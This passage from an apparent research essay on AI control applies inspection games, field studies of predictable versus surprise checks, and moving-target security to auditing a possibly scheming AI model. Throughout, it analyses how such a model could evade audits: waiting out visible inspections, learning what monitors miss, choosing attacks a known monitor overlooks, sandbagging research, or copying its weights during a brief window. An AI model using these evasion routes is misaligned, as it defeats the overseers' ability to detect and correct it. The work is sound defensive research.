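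None of these models was designed for AI, and the ones with several violations may not fit any existing inspection system either. Avenhaus and Krieger know of no such model that arose from a real inspection problem, and they advise researchers to model actual applications carefully before generalising further. Avenhaus warns in *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004) that even a small change to a solved problem can change the answer in unexpected ways. The assumptions therefore need to be checked one at a time.

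Inspections in von Stengel's game never miss a violation they examine. Avenhaus and Krieger allow for misses and solve the version with a single intended violation. In the ten-period example, if each inspection misses 20% of the violations it examines, the violator's expected gain rises from 0.64 to 0.70. At a miss rate of 60%, it rises to 0.84. With equal stakes, once inspections miss more than half of violations, the violator expects to gain from violating even when it knows an inspection is coming. It is then certain to violate at some point, and picks the period at random.

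An AI overseer could easily be on the wrong side of that line. A careful human audit of an agent's work might catch most deliberate sabotage, or it might miss most of it, especially when the work is long and technical. Von Stengel lists missed detections as an extension still to be worked out for the case of several violations. They would complicate the result about ignoring *k*, because an inspection that finds nothing would no longer prove that no violation occurred in that period.

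Another assumption is that the violator sees each inspection. That suits arms control better than AI, where a person can read a model's records after it has finished without the model detecting it. Avenhaus and Krieger show that visible inspections favour the violator. If the inspector hides its two inspections in the ten-period game, the violator's expected gain from a single intended violation falls from 0.64 to 0.60.

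Hiding inspections helps more once there are enough of them. With equal stakes, six hidden inspections in ten periods deter the violator completely, because it faces a 60% chance of being caught whenever it acts. If the six inspections are visible, the violator can wait to see whether they run out, so it still has an expected gain of 0.10. Visible inspections deter it completely only if they cover every period.

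With only two inspections, however, an overseer that cares mainly about preventing harm might prefer to make them visible. If they are hidden, the violator acts and succeeds 80% of the time. If they are visible and the inspector has committed to its schedule, the violator waits until both have been used, which happens early enough only 64% of the time. The violator still slightly prefers visible inspections because it is never caught. An overseer that needs a catch to learn that a model is scheming may prefer to hide them, since under a visible, committed schedule there is nothing to find until the model succeeds.

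### Unknown stakes and no fixed end

The inspector also has to know the penalty factor. Avenhaus and Krieger say their theory only works if both sides know the payoffs, and nobody knows what a scheming model would consider a gain or a loss. A wrong estimate in either direction helps the violator. Suppose the true penalty factor is 1 and the violator intends one violation. If the inspector assumes there is no penalty, it uses up its inspections too readily, and a violator that waits for them to run out can expect to gain 0.80 instead of 0.64. If the inspector assumes a factor of 9, it inspects in the first period with a probability of only 8%, and the violator can expect to gain 0.83 by violating at once.

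A scheming model that is caught might lose only its later chances. The end of the game already takes those away, so the penalty factor would be zero. The best schedule then makes every set of inspection periods equally likely. With two inspections over ten periods, that means a 20% chance of inspection in the first period. The model would succeed 0.80 times on average if it intended one violation and 2.67 times if it intended eight. If the overseer wrongly assumed a factor of 1, the average for one intended violation would rise only slightly, to 0.82. An overseer that can't tell whether the factor is 0 or 1 is therefore safer assuming 1.

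Rewards in von Stengel's game depend on how many violations have already succeeded, not on when they happen. But a model's opportunities differ from day to day. It may spend nine days on routine work and one on a system where it could do lasting damage. The inspection probabilities should then depend on the task as well as the time period, and the simple formula no longer applies.

Finally, both sides know how many periods the game lasts. A developer may not know when it will retire a model, and its reviewers usually get new hours every week or month. If unused hours expire, each month is a new game, and a model that could see the reviewers' remaining budget would have a reason to wait for the end of each month. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number.

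Suppose the overseer inspects in each of ten periods with an independent probability of 20%. It still uses two inspections on average if the game runs to the end, but the model can't use one inspection to predict the next, and it never sees the overseer run out. With a penalty factor of 1, the model's expected gain is 0.60 for one intended violation and 1.08 for two, compared with 0.64 and 1.14 under the fixed stock. The fixed stock holds the model to a lower gain if it intends five or more violations (2.14 against 2.50 for eight), because a fixed stock becomes harder to escape with every period that passes without an inspection. A constant rate will sometimes require more than two inspections, so the overseer needs some slack in its budget, but it doesn't need a known end date or a count of the inspections left.

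## Predictable and unpredictable timing

If inspections come at random at a constant rate, the other side can't predict the next one from the time since the last. But an inspector can sometimes get the same good behaviour from fewer inspections by announcing the dates. Economists have identified when this is possible, and several field studies have measured how much less effective checks are when they are predictable.

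### When surprise pays

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an employer who hires somebody for a long project. At every moment the employee either works or shirks, and the employer can't see which. The project ends in a breakthrough, which only work can cause, or a breakdown, which only shirking can cause. The employer commits to a schedule of inspections and pays for each one. In the simplest version, an inspection reveals any past shirking, and the employer ends the project if there was any. The employer wants the cheapest schedule that keeps the employee working.

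Random inspections are cheapest when work mainly prevents breakdowns, as it does for a guard at a nuclear plant, but inspections at fixed intervals are cheapest when it mainly produces breakthroughs, as it does for an entrepreneur with a new product.

An inspection takes place only if the project is still running, and shirking changes how long it is likely to run. Suppose a shirker's project has a 50% chance of breaking down each year, while a diligent employee's project carries on indefinitely. An inspection fixed for the end of the second year would reach a shirker only 25% of the time, because the project has usually broken down by then. If the employer instead tosses a coin to choose between the end of the first year and the end of the third, the early inspection would reach a shirker 50% of the time and the late one 12.5%, for an average of 31%. The employer still pays for one inspection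 of a diligent employee, at the same average date, but is a quarter more likely to inspect a shirker.

With breakthroughs, choosing the inspection date by coin flip is worse for the employer than fixing it. Suppose a diligent employee's project has a 50% chance of succeeding each year, while a shirker's continues indefinitely. A shirker is now certain to be inspected, whatever the date. But the employer pays to inspect a diligent employee only if the project hasn't already succeeded, and the chance of having to pay is 25% with the fixed date and 31% with the coin flip. The coin flip therefore raises the expected cost without making a shirker any more likely to be inspected.

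So how an employee feels about the timing of punishment depends on how they are shirking. Someone whose shirking will probably wreck the project soon is in effect impatient. An early punishment matters a lot to them and a late one hardly at all, so a gamble between the two is worse for them than a fixed date in the middle. Someone whose shirking drags the project out is more patient, so the gamble adds little to the threat.

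With the coin toss, an employee who gets through the first year without an inspection knows the next two years are safe. The best random schedule avoids this flaw by keeping the chance of an inspection the same at every moment, however long ago the last one was.

Choosing the right kind of schedule can greatly reduce the number of inspections needed. Suppose unrelated events end projects at an average rate of one a year, shirking adds breakdowns at the same rate, and a job with no inspections is worth twice as much to a shirker as to a worker. Fixed inspections must then happen about every four months, or 2.4 times per project on average, while random ones must happen every six months on average, or 2.0 times per project. If work instead adds breakthroughs at that rate, and shirking causes no breakdowns, fixed inspections average 0.33 per project and random ones 0.5. Ball and Knoepfle show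 that with other numbers, the wrong kind of schedule can require arbitrarily many times more inspections than the right one.

The best timing changes when inspections are less reliable. If shirking leaves evidence only gradually, a second inspection soon after a clean one is nearly worthless, and random schedules sometimes put two close together. When inspections are fairly precise, the best policy against breakdowns is to hold no inspections for a set period after each one, then possibly inspect at the end of that period, and keep a constant chance of inspection from then on. When inspections are imprecise, fixed intervals are best even against breakdowns. But if a burst of good work just before an inspection can make up for earlier shirking, as cramming can before an exam, random timing becomes best again.

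A scheming model's attempt at one decisive harmful act resembles a breakdown, except that the model wants it to happen. The theory can include this difference by adding the model's gain from the act to its payoff from shirking. Random audits are then the better choice under the theory, provided that they are reliable. A model that quietly does worse research than it could is closer to the employee who delays a breakthrough, and in that case audits on fixed dates are better. An overseer facing both threats may therefore want both kinds of audit, such as a thorough review of research every quarter and random checks on actions that could do immediate damage.

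### Moving the violation elsewhere

An experiment on drunk driving in Rajasthan, India, compared predictable and unpredictable checks. Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, describe a small first round in 2010 and a larger one in 2011, which covered 183 police stations serving about 30 million people. Researchers chose at random which stations would set up roadblocks, and how often. Some stations always used the place where the local police chief thought they would catch the most drunk drivers, on the same day each week if possible. Others used one of the chief's top three places, chosen at random each night. Both kinds of roadblock ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three nights a week.

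During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% at stations with roadblocks, compared with stations that had none. Most of the reduction came from rotating roadblocks, which cut accidents by 29% and deaths by 30%, while fixed roadblocks had no significant effect. The paper's abstract gives the 17% and 25% as the effect of rotating roadblocks alone, but its detailed results and J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary from the research network that supported the trial, give them as the effect of both kinds together.

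The difference between rotating and fixed roadblocks was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Daytime accidents rose by nearly 10% at the rotating stations, perhaps because some people started drinking earlier, so some of the accidents avoided at night may have happened during the day instead.

Drivers seem to have avoided the fixed roadblocks by taking other roads. The police had picked the fixed sites because they expected to catch more drunk drivers there, but after the first two weeks they caught slightly fewer. The results from a final night of checks fit this explanation less well. That night, the police moved to the second-best road at every station that took part. Stations that had already had roadblocks caught far fewer drunk drivers than stations that had never had them, even where all the earlier roadblocks had been on the best road. Duflo and colleagues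 suggest that drivers who met a roadblock on one road may have expected more on the others.

Fish vendors in Chile could avoid inspectors in a similar way. The government bans the sale of hake, a popular and badly overfished species, every September while it breeds. Vendors travel in groups called circuits, which set up in different street markets on different days. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, worked with the national fisheries agency to randomly assign 106 circuits to three groups during the 2015 ban. Inspectors visited 39 on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one, and left 23 alone. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Undercover shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls and tried to buy hake.

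Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with circuits without inspections. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. If the two schedules had worked equally well, a gap this large would have occurred by chance less than 4% of the time.

Vendors on predictable schedules tended to keep selling in the markets inspectors didn't visit. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the agency chose which markets to visit within each circuit, partly for its own convenience. But it fits the experimental result, and the theory of where to put audits would predict the same for any target the inspector is known to leave alone.

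### Slacking off and tidying up

A nursing home can work harder at some times than at others. US rules require an unannounced inspection of every home at least once every 15 months, and about once a year on average. Although the date is secret, 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one.

Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, tracked the homes' effort week by week, using payroll records and data on practices such as giving patients antipsychotic drugs. Effort stayed somewhat high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check that the home had fixed its problems. It then fell, and rose again as the next inspection approached. Patients' chances of survival followed the same pattern. The health of newly admitted patients hardly changed over the cycle, so sicker admissions are unlikely to explain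 the changes in survival.

Each extra percentage point of inspection risk produced less extra effort than the one before, so spreading the risk evenly should produce more effort overall. Suppose a 2% weekly risk of inspection produces 10 units of extra effort and a 4% risk produces only 14. If homes make no extra effort when there is no risk, a steady 2% gives 10 units every week, while alternating between no risk and 4% gives an average of 7.

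No regulator has tried fully unpredictable inspections of these homes, so Gandhi and colleagues simulated them with a model fitted to the data. They estimate that the present threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year. Making the timing unpredictable, with the same number of inspections, would save 10% more, or nearly 90 lives a year. Doing 10% more inspections on the present schedule would save about as many. Unpredictable timing would also leave regulators with 2.7% less information about the quality of homes in an average week, because some homes would go unchecked for longer. These figures depend on homes responding to a constant risk of inspection as the model predicts, which nobody has observed.

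Restaurants sometimes get a much shorter warning. In Los Angeles County, hotels and food courts often house several food businesses, and an inspector may check more than one on the same day, so the later ones can find out that an inspector is in the building. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared inspections of the same business on different days, using 9,545 inspections of 1,913 such businesses. When a business was the only one in its building to be inspected that day, inspectors found 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more of the most serious kind.

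This comparison probably understates the effect of a warning, because it groups the first business an inspector visits on a busy day, which has no warning, with the businesses that have one. The absolute increase is still modest, at about 0.28 extra violations per inspection on top of an average of 3.6.

A longer warning seems to matter more. During the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona replaced some visits to places such as hospitals and nursing homes with video inspections arranged in advance. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) tracked five violations that inspectors test for in both formats. Inspectors found 53% fewer of them by video, and the drop disappeared once visits resumed. Some of the drop may be due to the video format rather than the warning. But in the first visits after the video inspections, inspectors found 28% more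 violations of all kinds than before the change, which suggests that standards had slipped.

### Why the effects differ in size

| Setting | Less predictable checks | More predictable checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadblocks in Rajasthan | 29% fewer night accidents | No significant effect | Experiment |
| Fish markets in Chile | 19 points fewer stalls selling hake | 6 points fewer, not significant | Experiment |
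| US nursing homes | 10% more lives saved than now | 13% fewer lives saved than now | Simulation |
| Food businesses in Los Angeles | 7.75% more violations found | Comparison level | Same businesses on different days |

The Los Angeles percentage measures how much inspectors find, while the others measure how people behave or what happens as a result. The nursing home figures compare fixed dates and random dates with a system that is already partly unpredictable. Moving from fixed dates to random ones would raise the number of lives saved by about a quarter. In Chile, the estimated effect of surprise inspections was roughly three times that of predictable ones, although the estimate for predictable inspections is too imprecise for the exact ratio to be reliable.

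Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how easily people could adjust. A driver can easily take another road, and a vendor can easily sell on another day. A nursing home has to find staff and later let them go, and Gandhi and colleagues estimate that making such changes quickly is expensive. A restaurant that learns an inspector is in the building has time to clean a counter but not to replace a broken refrigerator.

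An AI agent could probably adjust at least as easily as a driver, since it needs no new staff or equipment to behave well on one task and badly on the next. If a model could tell which tasks its overseer checks, predictable audits might achieve very little, as the fixed roadblocks did. The Rajasthan trial tested predictable places more than predictable times, because every roadblock operated during the same three hours. The equivalent mistake for an overseer would be to audit only the same few kinds of task, even on random dates.

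### What more frequent checks teach

Auditing more often may not improve a disappointing audit programme. In Rajasthan, police stations that ran fixed roadblocks three nights a week had no fewer accidents than stations that ran them once a week, and they caught fewer drunk drivers per night. Where the roadblocks rotated among locations, night accidents fell further as roadblocks became more frequent, and the number of drunk drivers caught per night did not drop.

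Drivers learned about the roadblocks quickly. In the first two weeks, fixed roadblocks caught more drunk drivers than rotating ones only at stations with one roadblock a week. At stations with two or more, the advantage of the better site had already disappeared. Duflo and colleagues also looked only at places where the police checked the best road about once a week under both systems. There, catches fell with each additional roadblock at the fixed stations but not at the rotating ones. Drivers near a rotating station could not be sure that any road was safe, so learning about the roadblocks helped them less.

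The Chilean trial also varied how often stalls were inspected. Weekly inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 16 percentage points, while inspections twice a week reduced it by 7. The gap is not statistically significant. If frequency made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 28% of the time. The result is a reason to take seriously the possibility that more frequent inspections work less well, but it doesn't show that they do.

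The vendors' tactics are better evidence that they learned something. Some began to hide their hake. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it before the ban, which inspectors tended to accept. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tactics, and after a fourth inspection virtually all of them did. In areas far from any inspections, the shoppers found no stalls using either. Inspections reduced open sales of hake by about 18 percentage points but total sales, including hidden and iced hake, by only 13, so an agency that counted only what was on display would have overestimated its success.

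Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which vendors learn from each inspection. A vendor who is inspected comes to expect more inspections, which discourages selling, but also learns what the inspectors overlook. Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 20% chance of an inspection on any day and expects to be fined if one comes. After several more inspections, the vendor puts the chance at 50% but has learned how to avoid 70% of fines. The perceived risk of a fine on any day has therefore fallen from 20% to 15%.

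In their model, this problem is temporary. Once vendors have nothing left to learn, inspecting more often deters them more. In a simulation of 30 periods, frequent inspections worked better at first, worse between about the 12th and 24th periods, and then better again. A ban that lasts a month may end before that final stage.

Random timing protects only against a model learning when and where checks happen. A surprise inspection reveals what the inspectors look for just as clearly as an expected one. To counter that, an inspector has to improve, vary or hide the check itself. Hiding it is easier for people overseeing an AI agent than for police at a roadblock, because drivers can see the roadblock, while a person can read an agent's records without the agent knowing. The model learns nothing from such an audit unless the results reach it in some other way, such as through training.

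Extra inspections also appear to help more when their timing is unpredictable. In the nursing home simulations, unpredictable timing made them 50% more effective at saving lives. Together with the Rajasthan results, this suggests that an overseer with money for more audits should first make sure the existing ones are hard to predict.

What people learn can also help the inspector, because once they believe in a threat, a short and concentrated reminder may be enough. In Rajasthan, the effect of the roadblocks on drunk driving took an estimated 91 days to wear off after the last one. Duflo and colleagues used their data to simulate other campaigns. For a single campaign among drivers who weren't used to roadblocks, the best design lasted 82 days and put 35% of the roadblocks on the most popular road. If campaigns came regularly and drivers knew roughly what to expect, the best one lasted only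 21 days and put 75% of the roadblocks on that road.

### From people to AI models

Some of this evidence applies fairly directly to AI companies, because their staff are much like the people inspected in the nuclear, food and drug industries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers unannounced random spot checks of AI developers, because a predictable schedule could give a company time to select documents or influence how its staff behave. Nuclear, food and drug inspectors already make unannounced visits for similar reasons.

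This evidence is harder to apply to a scheming model. The people in these studies broke rules repeatedly, for a modest gain each time, and knew roughly what would happen if they were caught. A first-time drunk driver in Rajasthan faced a fine of at most about $50, the temporary loss of a vehicle and, in theory, jail. We don't know what a scheming model would count as a loss. The vendors also had only one month to sell hake during the ban, whereas a model might be able to wait much longer.

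The studies measured average violation rates, which matter less when a single success could be catastrophic. A 29% fall in night accidents is an excellent result for a police force, but if random audits reduced a model's chance of ever succeeding by the same proportion, from 10% to about 7%, the remaining risk would still be serious.

Averages also combine people who responded differently. Some drivers presumably stopped drinking before they drove while others carried on, so a slightly better policy would probably deter slightly more of them. Copies of one model may all respond in the same way, so a small change in the audit rate could make the difference between deterring none of them and deterring all of them. A field study of thousands of people gives little idea of the audit rate at which that would happen.

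How fast a model would learn is just as uncertain. Drivers and vendors learned by running into checks, which took days or weeks. A model that starts each session without memories might never learn this way, but it might work out a fixed audit pattern at once from documents it can read. Fixed roadblocks failed because drivers learned fast, so an overseer would want to know how fast its own models learn.

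Developers could investigate some of this in control evaluations. A stand-in attacker could face audits on a fixed schedule in some runs and a random one in others, with the same total number of audits in each run. Varying that total would show whether extra audits help under each schedule. The results would still depend on how closely the stand-in resembled a real scheming model, but they would concern an AI system making harmful attempts rather than drivers choosing routes.

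## Changing the defence itself: moving targets

An overseer can randomise when a check happens so that a model can't predict the timing, and can also change the check itself. Computer security researchers call this second method *moving-target defence*. The defender gives a system a random setting, keeps it secret and replaces it from time to time. An attacker who needs to know the setting has to learn it and use it before the next change.

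Most operating systems already place a program's contents at random positions in memory, so an attack that relies on finding something at a known position fails. The positions normally stay the same while the program runs. A moving-target defence would also change them during the run, or periodically restart the program with new ones.

The extra changes often help less than expected, as Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) argued in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*. The benefit ranges from nothing to a factor of millions, depending on how the attacker gets its information.

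### Pure guessing

Suppose the secret has *N* equally likely settings and the attacker can only guess. If the secret never changes, the attacker has no reason to repeat a guess. It finds the secret within *k* guesses with probability *k*/*N*, and needs (*N* + 1)/2 guesses on average.

If the defender picks a new setting after every guess, the attacker learns nothing from past failures. Each guess then has an independent 1/*N* chance of success, so the attacker needs *N* guesses on average and succeeds at least once in *k* guesses with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*k*.

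Dividing one average by the other gives 2*N*/(*N* + 1), which is always slightly less than 2. Against pure guessing, then, no rate of change can do more than double the attacker's expected work. With 1,000 settings, the chances of success are:

| Guesses | Fixed secret | New secret after every guess |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 50% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% |

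Changing the secret achieves little because each wrong guess rules out only one possibility. After 100 failures against a fixed secret, the attacker's next guess has a 1 in 900 chance of being right, and changing the secret only returns that chance to 1 in 1,000.

A defender could raise the average number of guesses just as much by doubling the number of settings and never changing the secret. A defender who does change the secret doesn't need to do so after every guess. If the secret changes every 100 guesses, the attacker needs about 950 guesses on average, close to the maximum average of 1,000.

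Catching the attacker matters far more than changing the secret. Suppose each wrong guess has a 1% chance of getting the attacker caught and shut out for good. The attacker's chance of ever finding a fixed secret then falls from 100% to 10%. Also changing the secret after every guess lowers that chance only to 9%.

### Five kinds of attack

Evans and colleagues divide attacks into five classes, according to how the attacker deals with the secret:

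| Class | What the attacker does | Effect of changing the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses a weakness that has nothing to do with the secret | None |
| Deputy | Gets the defended system, which knows the secret, to apply it | None |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | Guesses, sometimes covering many settings at once | At most doubles the expected work |
| Probing | Learns the secret, then acts on it | Large, if changes are fast enough |
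| Incremental | Learns the secret one part at a time | Can be very large |

Changing a secret doesn't stop circumvention or deputy attacks, because nothing the attacker knows goes out of date. A circumvention attack bypasses the secret, like a burglar who climbs through a window when the locks have been changed. A deputy attack works through someone or something that already has access, like a porter who lets the burglar in.

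Entropy reduction makes guessing easier but doesn't change the limit. If each guess covers 50 of the 1,000 settings, the attacker has only 20 different guesses. On average, it needs 10.5 guesses against a fixed secret and 20 against one that changes after every guess. The ratio is still below 2, but both defences are now weak.

Only in the last two classes does the attacker collect information that takes time to gather and that a change would make useless.

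### Learning the secret before it changes

Suppose a defender replaces the secret every *T* seconds, and an attacker who starts at a random moment needs *w* seconds to learn it and act on it. The attacker succeeds if no change happens in between. If *w* is less than *T*, the chance of that is

(*T* − *w*)/*T*

If *w* is *T* or more, the attacker always fails.

Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) used this formula in a test described in *MTD-Playground*. They built a small company network with a web server, an application server and a database, and changed the routes between them at random every 10, 20 or 30 seconds. They assumed that the attacker needs eight seconds to learn a route and use it, and in their main scenario it has to do this twice. Its chance of success is then (2/10)², or 4%, if the routes change every 10 seconds, 36% if they change every 20 seconds and 54% if they change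 every 30.

Farhad and colleagues sent real attack traffic through the network, but these success rates come from the formula, not from counting how many attacks succeeded. Their accuracy depends on the assumption that the attacker needs eight seconds. Against the fastest changes, an attacker that needed one second would succeed 81% of the time, one that needed five seconds would succeed 25% of the time, and one that needed ten would never succeed.

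The 4% also applies only to an attacker that gets one run. By the same study's estimate, an attacker that starts again whenever a route changes still finishes, but takes 311 seconds on average instead of 63, so the defence delays it by about four minutes. That delay could be very useful, but only if the defender has a monitor that can raise an alarm and cut off access within that time.

Evans and colleagues were pessimistic about this class for a related reason. Software can automatically turn what it has learned into an attack, perhaps in the time it takes to exchange two messages with the server. An AI model could probably act on new information much faster than a person, so changes meant to outpace people may be too slow.

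### Learning the secret in parts

Changing the defence helps most when the attacker has to gather information in stages. Evans and colleagues consider a secret made of four parts, each with 256 possible values. That gives 256⁴ combinations, or about 4.3 billion, which is too many for most attackers to guess the whole secret at once. But an attacker that can test one part at a time, and can tell when it has found the right value, needs at most 256 tries for each part. If the secret is fixed, the attacker finds all four parts within 1,024 tries, and needs 514 on average.

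Suppose the defender now replaces the whole secret after every *m* tries. An attacker that has found three of the four parts by then loses them all. To succeed, it has to find all four between one change and the next.

The chance of doing so takes only a little counting. The number of tries needed for any one part is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 256. Every combination of four such numbers therefore has probability 1/256⁴. The attacker succeeds if the four numbers add up to *m* or less. Each way of doing this corresponds to choosing which four of the *m* tries are the ones that find a part, and there are C(*m*, 4) ways to choose them. The chance of success between two changes is therefore

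C(*m*, 4) / 256⁴

This holds for *m* up to 259. Beyond that, some of the choices would require more than 256 tries for a single part, which can't happen.

| Secret replaced | Chance between two changes | Chance within 1,024 tries | Average tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 100% | 514 |
| Every 100 tries | 1 in 1,095 | 0.9% | 110,000 |
| Every 50 tries | 1 in 19,000 | 0.1% | 930,000 |
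| Every 25 tries | 1 in 340,000 | 0.01% | 8.5 million |
| Every 4 tries | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 17 million | 17 billion |

Even the slowest of these changes makes the attacker's work take more than 200 times longer, whereas pure guessing takes less than twice as long. Halving the interval between changes makes the work take roughly eight times longer again. The attacker then has half as much time to make four separate finds, so success within any one interval is about 16 times less likely, but there are twice as many intervals.

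Evans and colleagues nonetheless call replacement every 50 or 100 tries ineffective, because the attacker's chance "quickly exceeds 90%". By the formula above, reaching 90% takes about 250,000 tries if the defence changes every 100 tries, and about 2.1 million if it changes every 50. A program sending thousands of messages a second could make 250,000 tries in minutes, but an AI model that risks detection with each try almost certainly could not make that many.

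Infrequent changes are much less useful. If the defender replaces the secret only every 514 tries, the attacker has a roughly even chance of succeeding before each change.

The staged attack also depends on feedback. If the attacker couldn't tell when it had found a part, it would have to guess all four at once, which would take about 2.1 billion tries on average even against a fixed secret. Hiding this feedback slows the attack far more than replacing the secret every 100 tries, so a defender should look for ways to hide it before resorting to frequent changes.

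### Combining secrets

Two defences with different secrets can be much stronger than either alone. Suppose each has 1,000 possible settings. If the attacker has to get both right at the same time, and a failure doesn't reveal which one was wrong, the numbers of settings multiply, giving a million combinations to search. If it can test each defence separately, it needs only about 1,000 tries on average, around 500 for each.

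Evans and colleagues consider combining defences so that their strengths multiply the more promising way to improve them, since several weak secrets could together make a strong one. But they point out that it is hard to prove that two defences are independent, and that a careless combination can give the attacker openings that neither defence had alone. If the combination works, the defender can change the secrets at different times instead of all at once, as long as there is no long period in which none of them changes.

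They also describe a design that needs no secret. The defender runs several copies of a system with different settings, sends every input to all of them and treats any difference in their behaviour as a possible attack. If no input can defeat all the copies at once, the attacker gains nothing by learning the settings. The drawback is that the defender has to run everything several times, and the copies have to behave identically on ordinary inputs to avoid constant false alarms.

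### Security capacity

*Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense Games* (Maleki, Valizadeh and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to compare such defences on one scale. It models the contest as a *Markov chain*, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The state describes how much useful information the attacker has. In each time step, the defender makes a change with probability λ, the attacker makes an attempt with probability μ, or neither acts.

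Let π be the share of time the attacker would spend knowing everything it needs if the contest went on for ever. Maleki and colleagues prove that an attacker starting from the worst position has at most this chance of getting there within *T* steps:

*T* × π

To see why, suppose the attacker starts instead at a random moment of the endless contest, which can only help it. On average, it then spends *T* × π of the next *T* steps in the winning state. The chance that it spends any of those steps there can't be higher than that average.

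The *security capacity* of a defence is −log₂ π, the number of times 1 must be halved to reach π. A defence with capacity *c* limits the attacker's chance of winning within 2^*t* steps to 2^(*t* − *c*), so each extra unit of capacity halves the limit. With a capacity of 20, for example, the chance within 1,024 steps is at most about 1 in 1,000.

For a single secret with *N* settings, π is about μ/(λ*N*) when *N* is large. With 1,000 settings and both sides moving equally often, the capacity is about 10, which gives no guarantee over 1,000 steps.

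This formula is consistent with the factor-of-two limit, even though changing the secret ten times as often makes π ten times smaller. The limit applies to the attacker's chance of ever finding the secret, while π measures how much of the time the attacker holds it. Suppose the attacker tries to find the secret in half of all steps. Its chance of finding it at least once in 100 steps is about 5%, whether the defender changes the secret every ten steps on average or every hundred. Once the attacker has found the secret, it keeps it for about ten steps in the first case and a hundred in the second. Over a long contest, it therefore holds the secret 0.5% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second.

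Frequent changes therefore help more against harm that builds up than against a single decisive act. A model that had found a way to do slightly worse safety research unnoticed would lose that method at the next change, but a short opportunity would be enough for a model that needs only a moment to copy its weights elsewhere. For decisive acts, the bound can also be far too pessimistic, because it counts every step the attacker spends in the winning state when only the first one matters.

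Capacity grows quickly when the attacker has to find several targets at once. In another of their games, the defender hides targets among *N* places, and each change moves one target. The attacker has to know where several of them are at the same time. With 1,000 places and both sides moving equally often, the capacity is about 10 for one target, 18 for two and 25 for three. The attacker's chance of success within 1,000 steps is at most 0.4% with two targets and 0.003% with three.

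The attacker in this game knows when it has found a target, so the protection comes from the defender's changes, which keep making the attacker lose targets before it can find the last one. If the defender moves only a tenth as often as the attacker, the capacity with three targets drops from 25 to 15.

Maleki and colleagues also study layers, where the attacker can work on a defence only while it is beating the one before. In a small simulated example, the attacker took 24 steps on average to beat a single layer and 14,257 to beat three. That is close to 24 × 24 × 24, as if the layers' difficulties multiplied. Their theorem guarantees much less, a capacity of about 8, because the proof gives the attacker advantages it wouldn't have in practice.

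### What frequent change costs

Changing a secret uses resources even when nobody is attacking. In the test by Farhad and colleagues, changing routes every 10 seconds raised the load on the network's control processor from 7.6% to 14.9%. Messages from outside took 9.1 milliseconds to reach the web server instead of 5.2, although traffic between the internal servers became faster and no service was interrupted. Evans and colleagues cite an earlier system that replaced its secret ten times a second and slowed programs by 14% on average. This overhead seems bearable, but both sets of figures come from research systems.

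Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, asked when a moving target defence is worthwhile. In their game, an attacker and a defender compete for control of one system. The defender can use few resources to retake control, or more to also erase what the attacker has learned. The defender aims to make attacking a net loss, so that a rational attacker gives up.

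For many combinations of costs and attack speeds, the more expensive move didn't lower the cost of achieving this aim. It was valuable when it cost only slightly more than the cheap move and when the attacker's knowledge made its attacks much faster. The best policy also tended to jump from never using the expensive move to using it almost every time, although the change was gradual when attacks were very cheap compared with the defender's moves. A defender that makes occasional changes as a compromise may therefore do better to stop making them or make them much more often. Jones and colleagues stress that practical advice would need data from real systems, which their game doesn't include.

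Few organisations use these defences widely. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) give four reasons in *Rising From the Ashes*: the changes often have to happen within seconds, too fast for people to make them; the necessary expertise is scarce; a solution for one system rarely suits another; and nobody has a practical general method for deciding what to vary and how often. They suggest that AI agents could take over the work. But an overseer couldn't give that job to the model it was guarding against, or to another copy of it, because the model would then know the changes being kept secret from it.

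Moving-target defences are largely untested on AI agents themselves. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) analysed 92 papers on defending AI agents and found moving-target methods in about 5% of them, a smaller share than for any other type of defence. It warns that these methods can make agents unstable and much less reliable.

### Changing which check runs

An AI overseer could keep its choice of check secret. It might have several monitors, each good at detecting different things, and pick one at random for each task. This helps only if the model's success depends on knowing which monitor was picked.

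Suppose there are two monitors and two kinds of harmful attempt. Monitor A misses 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second, while monitor B misses 10% of the first and 80% of the second. A model that knows which monitor is running can choose the kind that monitor usually misses, and get through 80% of the time. If the overseer chooses the monitor by coin toss and the model doesn't know the result, either kind gets through only 45% of the time. But if both monitors miss 80% of the first kind, the model can make that kind of attempt and still get through 80% of the time.

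| | Model knows which monitor runs | Overseer picks one at random | Overseer runs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different weaknesses | 80% | 45% | 8% |
| Same weakness | 80% | 80% | 64–80% |

The 8% figure holds if the monitors' misses are independent for any given kind of attempt. In the bottom right, the figure is 64% if misses are independent and 80% if both monitors miss exactly the same attempts. Running both monitors catches at least as many attempts as choosing one at random, so random choice makes sense mainly when the overseer lacks the resources to run both, or when two sets of false alarms would overwhelm its reviewers.

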